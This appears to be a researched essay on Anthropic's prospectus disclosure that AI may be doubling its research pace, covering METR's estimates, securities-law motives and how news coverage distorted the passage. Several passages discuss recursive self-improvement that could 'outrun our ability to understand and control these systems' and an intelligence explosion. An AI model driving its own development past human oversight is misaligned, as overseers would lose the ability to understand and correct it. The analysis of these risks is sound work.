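Some of the evidence came from the researchers themselves. One said that testing an idea used to require a day or two of coding, so some experiments never happened, and that AI now let people test many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls on the company's chat system, the average answer was that the best internal model made staff about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

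METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause of the acceleration. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the computing power researchers use for experiments explains much of it. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy them more computing power.

Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. Doubling both doubles Anthropic's progress, while doubling only the labour raises it by a factor of about 1.46. After adjusting for the extra computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. But Anthropic might have bought less computing power if AI hadn't made it so useful, in which case some of the acceleration from the extra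 computing power is also due to AI.

In a November comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed another cause. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason through a problem before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later, and AI research assistants had little to do with it.

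This explanation fits the timing and Anthropic's view that AI did not cause the speed-up in 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's judgement about October 2026, but METR based that judgement partly on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see.

### Why "twice as fast" may not be a doubling under the policy

METR's "twice as fast" estimate and the doubling in Anthropic's policy are based on somewhat different measures. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to "aggregate capabilities". If Claude became much better at tasks with clear answers but only slightly better at deciding what to research, METR's measure could double before the policy's did. METR said the link between benchmark scores and broader ability was uncertain.

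METR and Anthropic also use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's own pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If that was an unusually slow period for the company, the recent speed-up looks larger than it should. Anthropic's policy partly avoids this problem by using the fastest pace the company sustained without much help from AI.

The policy's other baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. METR thinks progress is twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. If that's right, the other 20% would have happened anyway, so progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. To double that, Anthropic would need to reach 2.4 times its old pace.

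| AI's share of the increase | Pace without AI | Actual pace | Actual pace compared with pace without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0x | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| 80% | 1.2x | 2.0x | 1.67x |
| 50% | 1.5x | 2.0x | 1.33x |

On this rough calculation, METR's central figures fall short of the doubling described in the policy, but they are uncertain enough that the pace could have doubled. For example, if progress were three times as fast as before and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace would be about 2.1 times what it would have been without AI.

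If nostalgebraist is right, the threshold is even further away. Anthropic's faster pace since late 2025 would then have come mostly without AI's help. Once that pace had lasted for three model generations, it could become the new baseline, and Anthropic would have to double its pace again to reach the threshold.

The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson, a researcher who writes about AI progress, separates this question from the speed-up so far. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected. But they only moderately raised his expectation of an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that. Better models supply more research labour, but the extra labour might eventually achieve little without more chips for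 experiments. Davidson thinks the recent speed-up rules out the strongest version of this worry, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow research later.

Cotra's conclusion that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold is reasonable, but these differences leave it far from certain. They matter less for Anthropic's determination, because the policy lets the company count acceleration that it expects but has not yet seen.

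### The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2

In a system card dated four days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It had sounded more confident on 1 September, when it wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model remained "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and that its effect on the speed of research was "in line with current trends". But Anthropic's private figures suggested that the current trend was already close to double the old one, which makes the second statement less reassuring.

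In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here", Mowshowitz (2026) objected strongly to the later finding. He pointed out that METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9x only days earlier. If the company's progress had nearly doubled, it seemed wrong to say that its best public model had not met a threshold for doubled progress.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because a model can result from faster research without causing it. METR included an early version of Mythos 5.2 in its assessment under the name "Model 3 Early". That version's score is evidence of how quickly Anthropic was working, with the help of earlier models, when it built it. Mythos 5.2's effect on research would show up later, in the models it helps to build.

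This also explains how Anthropic could announce the determination a day later, because the determination was about the pace of the whole company, not one finished model. Similarly, a football club could say that its new striker isn't good enough to win the league, but that it expects to win next season with the players it is about to sign.

The two statements still nearly conflict. If Anthropic builds the future models partly with Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.2 contributes to the acceleration the company expects. For this reason, it seems appropriate that Anthropic admitted its assessment was uncertain.

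METR also tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, and in its summary of the evaluation (2026) called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. This is good evidence against the idea that Anthropic "may have achieved" recursive self-improvement with its newest model. It doesn't show much about whether progress had doubled, which could happen long before full automation. METR's observations date from 23 September, before it had finished studying Anthropic's internal data.

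### Claude's share of the work

According to Anthropic's September figures, the share of research and development led by Claude, always under human supervision, rose from zero in February to 26% in August. Huamani reports that Anthropic also called on other developers to publish similar figures regularly, using a public method, so that people could compare them over time and perhaps between companies.

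The 26% measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its share as slowly as people did, the company would not speed up at all. Huamani's report does not specify whether the figure is a share of staff time. If it is, and Claude finished its share instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, and the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from the work that Claude helps with but doesn't lead, or from the extra experiments it makes possible.

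The figures are more informative about the trend. Mowshowitz quotes a projection by the writer Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's data, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The straight-line projection is slower, reaching 100% around January 2028. Neither projection supports the claim that Claude was already building its successor alone in November.

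### Since the determination

METR has published more evidence about AI progress since 10 November, but apparently nothing about the determination itself. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly improving at the abilities that matter for AI research and that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. These findings support the general picture of rapid progress, but they can't show how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic.

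On 5 December, METR's home page still featured the October assessment and listed no work on the determination. Anthropic had written in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it planned "to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration". It does not appear to have done so by early December, so the short passage in the prospectus remained its fullest public explanation for deciding that the threshold was met.

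## Was the passage a warning, a legal precaution or promotion?

Journalists and commentators also disagreed about why Anthropic wrote the passage on acceleration. Some took it as a warning, others as protection against lawsuits or a way to advertise the power of the company's AI. Many of these opinions are about Anthropic's earlier statements, so they reflect views of the company's motives in general more than of this passage.

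### A warning

Two days after the first amendment, Januschewsky (2026), a German-speaking business consultant, argued in *Anthropic RSI-Warnung* that headlines about AI that builds itself had missed the real warning, which was about measurement. Anthropic had admitted that it noticed an acceleration only in hindsight. Januschewsky wrote that most reports left out the most interesting sentence in the new version.

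The admission matters because Anthropic's safety plans depend partly on knowing how fast its work is progressing. If it was late to notice an acceleration before, it could be late again, and might then start precautions late.

Anthropic had also been giving similar warnings for months. In its June essay, it argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop work on the most advanced AI. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown and wrote that recursive self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. According to the cover of its prospectus, that purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This gives the company some reason to tell the public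 about a danger even when the news might put off investors.

But many people doubt that Anthropic means its warnings. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quoted Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, as saying of the June proposal, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." He thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but would adopt the rest of Amodei's proposals only if the whole industry did.

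The harshest criticism came from people who share Anthropic's fears. Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he accused Anthropic of having "two faces", saying that its executives warn the public about uncontrollable systems while the company races to build them and boasts about this to investors. This is a serious charge about Anthropic's conduct, but a company can give a true warning about something it is doing itself, as cigarette makers do on every packet.

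### A legal precaution

Cigarette makers print those warnings because the law requires it, and some commentators gave a similar explanation for Anthropic's statements. In June, the blog rentierdigital linked the company's talk of self-improvement to the duty to disclose material risks in an S-1, but stressed that this was an inference, not a legal conclusion. In September, the commentary site The State of AI wrote that Anthropic faced a dilemma. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, had just publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, so if the company played this danger down in its prospectus, it would contradict the public statement of one of its own senior researchers.

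Anthropic's October wording looks like an attempt to deal with this. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a sentence that begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Anthropic told investors that some of its own people feared a catastrophe, but it didn't say whether the company agreed.

#### What the law requires

A company that registers shares for sale in the United States must disclose on Form S-1 the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh both the likelihood of an uncertain event and the size of its effect. A 10% chance of losing half of a company's value can therefore matter more than a near-certain loss of 1%. Anthropic would have found it hard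 to argue that a doubling of its rate of progress was immaterial just because it was uncertain.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement was misleading about a material fact when it took effect, or left out one that it had to include. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or was careless. Directors and underwriters (the banks that help sell the shares) can be liable too, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. Damages can't exceed the shares' offering price, but they can still be very large. Anthropic's sale raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

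Section 11 applies to the version that takes effect, so Anthropic could correct its October wording before the sale without being liable under that section for the earlier draft. The company and its banks therefore had a strong reason in early November to look for weak sentences.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies already on the stock market from some lawsuits over their forecasts. Investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over a forecast that turned out wrong if the company labelled it as a forecast and added meaningful cautions. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection. A company selling shares for the first time has no record of public forecasts for investors to judge it by, and it has an incentive to exaggerate. Judges may still find, under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, that specific warnings kept a forecast from misleading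 anyone. So a company in Anthropic's position has good reason to add detailed cautions to any statement about future models.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Omnicare* (2015) may explain another part of the wording, Anthropic's statement that it had not relied on what it had observed from current models. The Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. A reader who learns that Anthropic "met" a capability threshold would probably assume that it had seen an existing model do something new. The statement corrects that assumption in the same passage. The company's lawyers may therefore have considered it the most important clause, even though it weakened the news story. No public document confirms this.

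#### Risks that have already happened

Anthropic's change from "may not identify" an acceleration to "have in the past not identified" one is consistent with a series of rulings by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. The court has held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened.

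In March 2018, Google discovered a bug in its social network Google+ that had exposed users' private data for about three years. Investors who sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, said an internal memo had warned that disclosing the problem would attract regulators. Alphabet had already told investors that privacy failures could harm its business, and in its next two quarterly reports it said that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit let the main claims go ahead in 2021 and did not accept that fixing the bug had made the earlier warnings adequate.

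In the Facebook case, the company warned in its annual report for 2016 that improper access to users' data could damage its reputation and business. Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained such data. Facebook argued that its warning was about harm to the business, which had not yet happened. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the warning could be misleading because the improper access had already happened, even if the extent of the harm was unknown. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it.

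Both decisions came early in the cases, so the court decided only that investors could pursue their claims, not that the companies had misled them. The companies were already public, and the investors sued under an anti-fraud law that requires proof of intent or recklessness. A company selling its first shares has less protection because investors can sue it under Section 11, which requires proof of neither.

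Anthropic's October sentence had a similar problem if the company had already missed an acceleration. It described a failure to notice one as something that might happen and could lead to safety incidents. As in the Facebook case, the failure could already have happened even if it had caused no harm. Anthropic's August risk report discussed an acceleration during 2025, so the company knew about at least one before it filed the October version, but it is unclear whether this was the one it had noticed late.

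The claim that the court rulings caused the change is an inference, but another passage in the October prospectus gives it some support. ABC News reported that Anthropic wrote there that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". A careful lawyer would write this way about a risk that had already occurred. On 2 November, Anthropic made its warning about acceleration more like this one.

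The same reasoning fits Anthropic's determination that it had met the threshold. METR published its finding of roughly doubled progress on 5 November. If Anthropic had then made the determination but still told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, it would have been describing a past event as a future one. The amendment of 10 November removed that problem nine days before trading began.

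The law can explain why Anthropic made the disclosure to investors and worded it so carefully, but not what had happened inside the company. Lawyers would have had no reason to add "in the past" unless Anthropic thought it had missed an acceleration. So if the legal explanation is right, it makes the admission more credible.

#### Why Anthropic may have been quiet

Pearl wrote in Gizmodo that Anthropic had announced the change "quietly", which could suggest that the company was hiding it. But securities law also limits what a company may say while preparing to sell shares. Before the registration takes effect, written material that promotes the offering generally has to be part of a prospectus or meet strict conditions. If a company breaks these rules, which lawyers call "gun-jumping", the SEC can delay the sale, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. When *Playboy* published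 an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 share sale, Google added the whole interview to its prospectus to reduce the legal risk.

Despite these limits, Anthropic discussed the threshold publicly in the system card for Mythos 5.2, the day before it told investors about the determination. The two disclosures may differ legally because companies about to go public can usually keep releasing ordinary factual information for customers, under an exemption that does not cover forecasts. A system card describes a finished model, whereas the determination was partly a forecast. A press release saying that Anthropic expected its progress to double could easily have looked like an attempt to sell shares.

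So the lack of an announcement before 19 November is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to hide the news. Its silence afterwards is slightly stronger evidence. Companies are often cautious about what they say for 25 days after listing, while dealers may still have to give buyers a prospectus, but Amodei published a long essay on AI safety on 30 November, well within that period.

### Promotion

Warnings about powerful AI can also work as advertising. If a company says its software might escape human control, customers may conclude that it is capable enough to do their accounts. Some sceptics think Anthropic does this deliberately. In *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, published on the computing site Tom's Hardware, James (2026) asked whether the June essay was "more marketing hype and bluster from Claude HQ". According to the headline, the hidden message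 was that faster development requires more computing power. This would be a useful message for Anthropic to give investors, given how much it has committed to spend on computing.

Scientific American noted that Anthropic made its June proposal only days after confidentially filing for a share sale. It also quoted Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big AI companies were all joining the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement. The British technology site The Register presented the October prospectus as the culmination of an "AI hypefest". But in the extracts collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), its reporters mostly discussed money and who would control the company. One of them, Brandon Vigliarolo, doubted that Anthropic could easily pay for all its computing power. None of the extracts mentions the passage on acceleration.

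Anthropic had a business reason to tell investors that AI was speeding up its research. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as showing that the core business plan depended on this speedup. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that the prospectus also says Claude writes more than 90% of its own code, and it cited a leaked 2023 investor presentation in which Anthropic promoted a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". Investors who believed in this plan could have read "we have met this threshold" as good news about future products.

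The passage's placement among the risk factors is not very strong evidence against promotion, because the prospectus is the main sales document for the shares and the publicity rules left Anthropic few other places to make its case. The passage's content is better evidence. Anthropic admitted that it had failed to notice something important about its own work, which is an odd thing to advertise. It gave no figure for the acceleration, although METR had just published an impressive one, and on 10 November it made the wording duller.

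#### Did Anthropic play the danger down?

Mowshowitz had nearly the opposite complaint about the October version. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He said it wrote about existential risk only in the passive voice and treated the problem of giving AI the right goals as mostly mundane. The sentence beginning "Concerns have been raised" is a good example, since it is passive and Anthropic never said that it shared the concerns.

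ABC News, by contrast, thought Anthropic had given risk an unusual amount of attention. Both views could be right. The 90 pages on risk also cover competition, lawsuits and other ordinary business problems, so very few of those pages may be about human extinction.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic was not using fear to sell its shares. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* also suggests this. It reported that Hubinger's warning in September could complicate the share sale, which it would not do if talk of extinction reliably attracted investors.

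But Anthropic could still have been promoting itself by emphasising how powerful its AI was and saying less about how dangerous it might be. That would be the more natural approach for a company trying to sell shares. Mowshowitz's conclusions that the danger was understated and that self-improvement was central to the business fit this version of the promotion theory quite well. He was writing on 28 October, though, before Anthropic added its admission and its statements about the threshold, which made the prospectus somewhat more candid about the risk of moving too fast.

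### What would settle the question?

All three explanations can be true. Employees might sincerely want to warn people, lawyers might insist on precise wording, and executives might be pleased that the result made the company sound impressive. White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* quotes an essay arguing that Anthropic's safety justifications work because the company believes them. If so, asking whether the company is sincere or self-interested may not be useful, since it could believe that its success makes the world safer.

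Anthropic could also be right or wrong about how fast AI is improving, whatever its motive for the warning. In August, Siegler (2026) observed in *What if Anthropic is Right?* that many people now considered the company's positions on AI purely self-serving, and thought they had stopped asking whether those positions might be correct.

Legal precaution seems the most likely explanation for the change on 2 November. It accounts for the phrase "in the past", the timing and where Anthropic put the admission, while the other two explanations account for only some of these. It doesn't explain as well why Anthropic has spent so much time on recursive self-improvement outside the prospectus, where no disclosure rule required it to.

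SEC staff review a company's first registration statement and usually send questions, which often lead to changes in the text. Their correspondence with Anthropic may soon provide useful evidence. The agency publishes such letters no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which would be around mid-December. If the staff asked Anthropic whether it had already missed an acceleration, that would largely explain the new wording. If they did not raise the subject, the company or its advisers probably made the change on their own initiative, which would fit either caution or candour.

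Another test would be to compare prospectuses from other AI developers. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, sold shares to the public in June. If companies that rarely talk about AI safety make similar admissions when they have similar evidence, the law is probably the reason. If only Anthropic does so, its beliefs or its marketing would be a better explanation.

A company's willingness to set back its own business is the best evidence of its sincerity. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reported that Amodei, in his essay of 30 November, said Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A delay that long hurts a company in a close race, and is hard to explain as advertising or as a response to disclosure law. Critics still questioned Anthropic's motives, and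 Wright reported that some developers were accusing it of interfering with competing AI projects. Amodei announced the delay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so it doesn't show whether the company would have announced such a setback while it was still trying to sell them.

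## How much of the coverage mentioned the passage, and how did its wording change as it spread?

Many people who read about the amended prospectus probably never learned of its passage on acceleration. General news reports led with the company's finances and, a week later, with its share price. Technology sites did cover the passage, but some based their accounts on TechCrunch's and repeated its mistakes along with its quotations.

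### What general reports led with

Six reports from 2 and 3 November give some idea of how news of the first amendment reached people who weren't looking for AI safety coverage. All six had headlines about money. Nolan's headline in the business magazine Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), stressed the bad news. Deutscher's on the technology site SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026), put the good news first. Kitson's on the Irish site TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (2026), mentioned only sales, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) put future spending first. The other two reports were from the Associated Press and PPC Land, a site about online advertising, where Rijo led with the operating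 loss.

Only Rijo mentioned AI safety in the headline or accompanying summary. The summary listed "new AI safety text" last of four things in the amendment, after revenue, the loss and the spending commitments.

The Associated Press report, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), is about 200 words long and doesn't mention the threshold, the acceleration or any risk from AI. It comes closest with a link, on the words "the Claude chatbot", to an earlier AP article about Claude and self-improvement. The omission could affect many readers because other outlets republish AP's reports, as Netscape's news page did with this one. AP did cover METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled elsewhere, so some of its readers will have heard about the acceleration from that coverage.

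Rijo quoted "may imminently meet" in the second paragraph of an article that PPC Land estimates takes 51 minutes to read. A plain-language summary then explained that Anthropic's technology "may soon be speeding up its own research enough" to bring in "extra safety rules". This is a good short description for people new to the subject, because it keeps the "may" and the word "enough" makes clear that the news was about the size of the speed-up. "Extra safety rules" is a little too strong, since most of what Anthropic lists at the threshold is work it had already planned.

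A report with a financial headline may still cover the passage. PPC Land described it accurately under a headline about the cost of computing, while AP's report had a similar headline but didn't mention the passage. Time and space may partly explain the difference. AP's report is timestamped 12:06 p.m. in New York on the day of the filing, more than nine hours before PPC Land's. A reporter who has to summarise hundreds of pages by lunchtime will look for the new quarterly results, which are easy to find and which investors are waiting for.

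Six reports can't show what share of all the coverage mentioned the passage, or how many people read each article. All six are in English and about the first amendment, and none are from television or social media. But TechCrunch noticed the same pattern at the time, and began its own report by observing that much of the attention had gone to the updated financial figures.

### Coverage of the second amendment

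The determination of 10 November competed with even bigger news. On the day Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, it also filled in the price range it had left blank in the first amendment. According to Semblen's *Anthropic IPO filing and pricing*, which compares outlets' coverage of the share sale, the company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each and raise up to $64.4 billion. Google, Nvidia and other companies had agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. Financial journalists would have had little reason to look for another story in the risk factors.

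By 22 November, Semblen had collected 105 articles and posts from 66 sources. Its timeline has entries for both amendments, and neither mentions the threshold. This is only weak evidence about the articles, because a timeline leaves out most of what it summarises. The collection also follows the filing and pricing of the shares, so it may not include articles mainly about AI research.

Some of the story did concern AI safety. The timeline includes Amodei's promise at the Nasdaq opening bell on 19 November to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", and protests outside the exchange and Anthropic's offices. People who followed the share sale could therefore have known that Anthropic's work was controversial without knowing that the company had met a threshold in its own safety policy.

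### From the filing to TechCrunch and beyond

According to Januschewsky, Julie Bort of TechCrunch was the first journalist to report the new risk factors. Bort's report appeared in other languages within two days, and Hunt rewrote it in English for the news site El-Balad on the evening of 2 November. The table shows what happened to five details, using Сизов's Ukrainian translation in place of TechCrunch's original.

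| What Anthropic wrote | TechCrunch, as Сизов translated it | Hunt | IT之家 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It "may imminently meet" the threshold | Quoted, but "on the verge" in the opening | Kept | "May soon" in the text, "close at hand" in the headline |
| The estimate was about future models | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| It had "not designated" any current model as exceeding the threshold | Quoted, then restated as none having crossed it | Both versions, with the looser one first | Only the claim that none has crossed it |
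| It had failed to notice an earlier acceleration | Quoted, but explained as unnoticed leaps in its models | Left out | Same as TechCrunch |
| It was still assessing the data | Quoted | Kept | Kept |

The statement about current models is the most important of these because it shows that Anthropic was not announcing a new ability of Claude's. It remained in the coverage at every step, but its wording became more definite. TechCrunch quoted Anthropic correctly, then added, as if it were a separate point, that according to the filing none of the models had yet crossed the threshold. This was a stronger version of the sentence it had already quoted.

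The stronger version appears in both the Ukrainian and the Chinese translations, so it almost certainly began with TechCrunch. IT之家 also translated the quotation as a finding that no model had crossed the line, which removed the careful wording altogether. That error at least counts against the idea that Claude was already building itself.

Two other mistakes in the Chinese article, about missed leaps in particular models and a promise to keep people involved in research, also seem to come from TechCrunch, since both appear in the Ukrainian translation. In each case TechCrunch printed Anthropic's own words next to its paraphrase, so the translators, or any careful reader, could have noticed the difference.

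#### What the rewrites changed

Hunt begins with "Anthropic told TechCrunch on Monday", but TechCrunch was quoting a public document, and nothing in the translations suggests that Anthropic had spoken to it. A reader might therefore think that Anthropic had briefed a reporter about its future models during the weeks when securities law restricts what a company may say about itself.

Hunt's rewrite also left out Anthropic's admission that it had missed an acceleration before. But Hunt asked a useful question that TechCrunch had not, about what evidence had led Anthropic to think it would soon meet the threshold.

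IT之家 made the technology sound more dramatic by translating Anthropic's phrase "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" into Chinese as explosive technological progress brought about by AI. The doubling that the policy requires would be a very large change, but "explosive" will remind many readers of an intelligence explosion.

The Chinese article doesn't name TechCrunch, and it introduces one of TechCrunch's observations, that many people had dismissed recursive self-improvement as a buzzword, with the words "IT之家 noticed". The Chinese portal ifeng posted the text at 4:14 p.m. on 3 November, with a notice that a user had uploaded it to its publishing platform and that ifeng provided only storage. Six minutes later Sina, another large portal, carried the same text as IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进（RSI）近在眼前* (2026).

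El-Balad, ifeng and Sina all relied on one TechCrunch article, so someone who saw the story on all three could easily have mistaken them for independent reports that agreed. This can mislead careful writers too. Januschewsky could not open the filing and relied on matching quotations from several reproductions, which the blog post describes as independent. If some of them had copied TechCrunch, their agreement would show only that they had copied it correctly. Rijo, who linked to the amendment and described it in detail, gives the same words for the main quotation, so it was right in this case.

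#### Shorter versions

People often see only the line or two that a search engine or social network displays with a link, and qualifications are easily lost in so little space. In Argentina, Samaniego (2026), in *Anthropic advierte que podría estar cerca de que la IA se mejore*, wrote on the site Cultura Geek that Anthropic "podría estar cerca" ("could be close") to AI that improves by itself. The title supplied for search engines omitted the "could" and read "Anthropic la ve cerca" ("Anthropic sees it as close").

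The description that went with that shorter title was more accurate than either headline. It reported that Anthropic had told the SEC it could soon cross "un umbral clave" ("a key threshold"), while both headlines were about self-improving AI and went further than Anthropic had. Hunt's one-line description kept both "may soon" and the point about current models, though it also repeated that Anthropic had "told TechCrunch" the news. In all of these, even where "may imminently meet" is quoted exactly, the meaning is unclear unless the reader knows what the threshold measures.

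#### Reading the wrong version

Writers who check the prospectus can still quote outdated wording if they open an old version. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, mocked the company for evasive language, including the sentence saying that Anthropic "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterwards. Carpenter quoted the sentence correctly but linked to the original filing of 26 October.

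On 2 November, Anthropic had replaced that sentence with an admission that it had already missed an acceleration. Carpenter was criticising the company for being vague about something it had since stated more plainly, and readers of the commentary would not have learned about the determination either. Secondhand reports such as Сизов's were more current on this point than a direct quotation from the company's prospectus.

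### Does an accurate article repair an overreaching headline?

TechCrunch's report contained nearly everything a reader needed to correct its opening. Januschewsky thought the "very close" headline then in circulation was exaggerated but had some basis, since "imminently" is a strong word for a prospectus. That is a fair defence of "close", but Anthropic used "imminently" about the threshold, which is different from an AI that builds itself, and readers would learn this only well into an article.

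Research on headlines suggests that reading the full article helps less than one might expect. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues gave people articles with headlines that stressed either the main point or a minor one. One article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% in the past year after falling by 10% over a decade. Some people saw a headline about the downward trend, and others saw one about burglaries going up.

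A misleading headline affected what people remembered from factual articles like this one, and what conclusions they drew from opinion articles. One opinion article gave an expert's view that genetically modified food was safe alongside a less qualified person's worries. People who read it under a headline about health risks tended to be more pessimistic, although the text was the same. Ecker and colleagues argued that a headline influences how people interpret what follows, and that people then find it hard to revise their first impression.

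Something similar could easily happen with Anthropic's passage. Readers who have just seen a headline saying the company is very close to self-building AI may take "may imminently meet" as confirmation, because they have already inferred from the headline what the threshold is. They might then read the sentence about current models as a minor detail about timing.

The experiment doesn't match the November coverage exactly, though, because its misleading headlines were literally true and only stressed the wrong thing. A headline that treats the threshold as self-building AI goes beyond what Anthropic wrote. Such a headline could mislead people more, or some of them could notice the mismatch and trust it less. People who read technology news may also know enough to question the claim.

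Sundar and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links, from 2017 to 2020, and found that about 75% of the shares came from people who had not clicked on the link. Sharing without clicking was more common with politically extreme content and with content that matched the user's own politics.

That figure may not hold for technology news in 2026. The data are several years old and come from one social network, and some people may have read an article elsewhere before sharing it. Even if the true share were half as large, many of the people who pass the story on would not see a correction inside the article. The preview would matter more for them, and the preview Gizmodo supplied left out the article's subheading, "RSI isn't happening".

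Neither study covers readers of the Associated Press report on the first amendment. The report's headline matched its article, so those readers had no false impression to correct, but they could have read the whole article without learning that Anthropic expected to meet the threshold.
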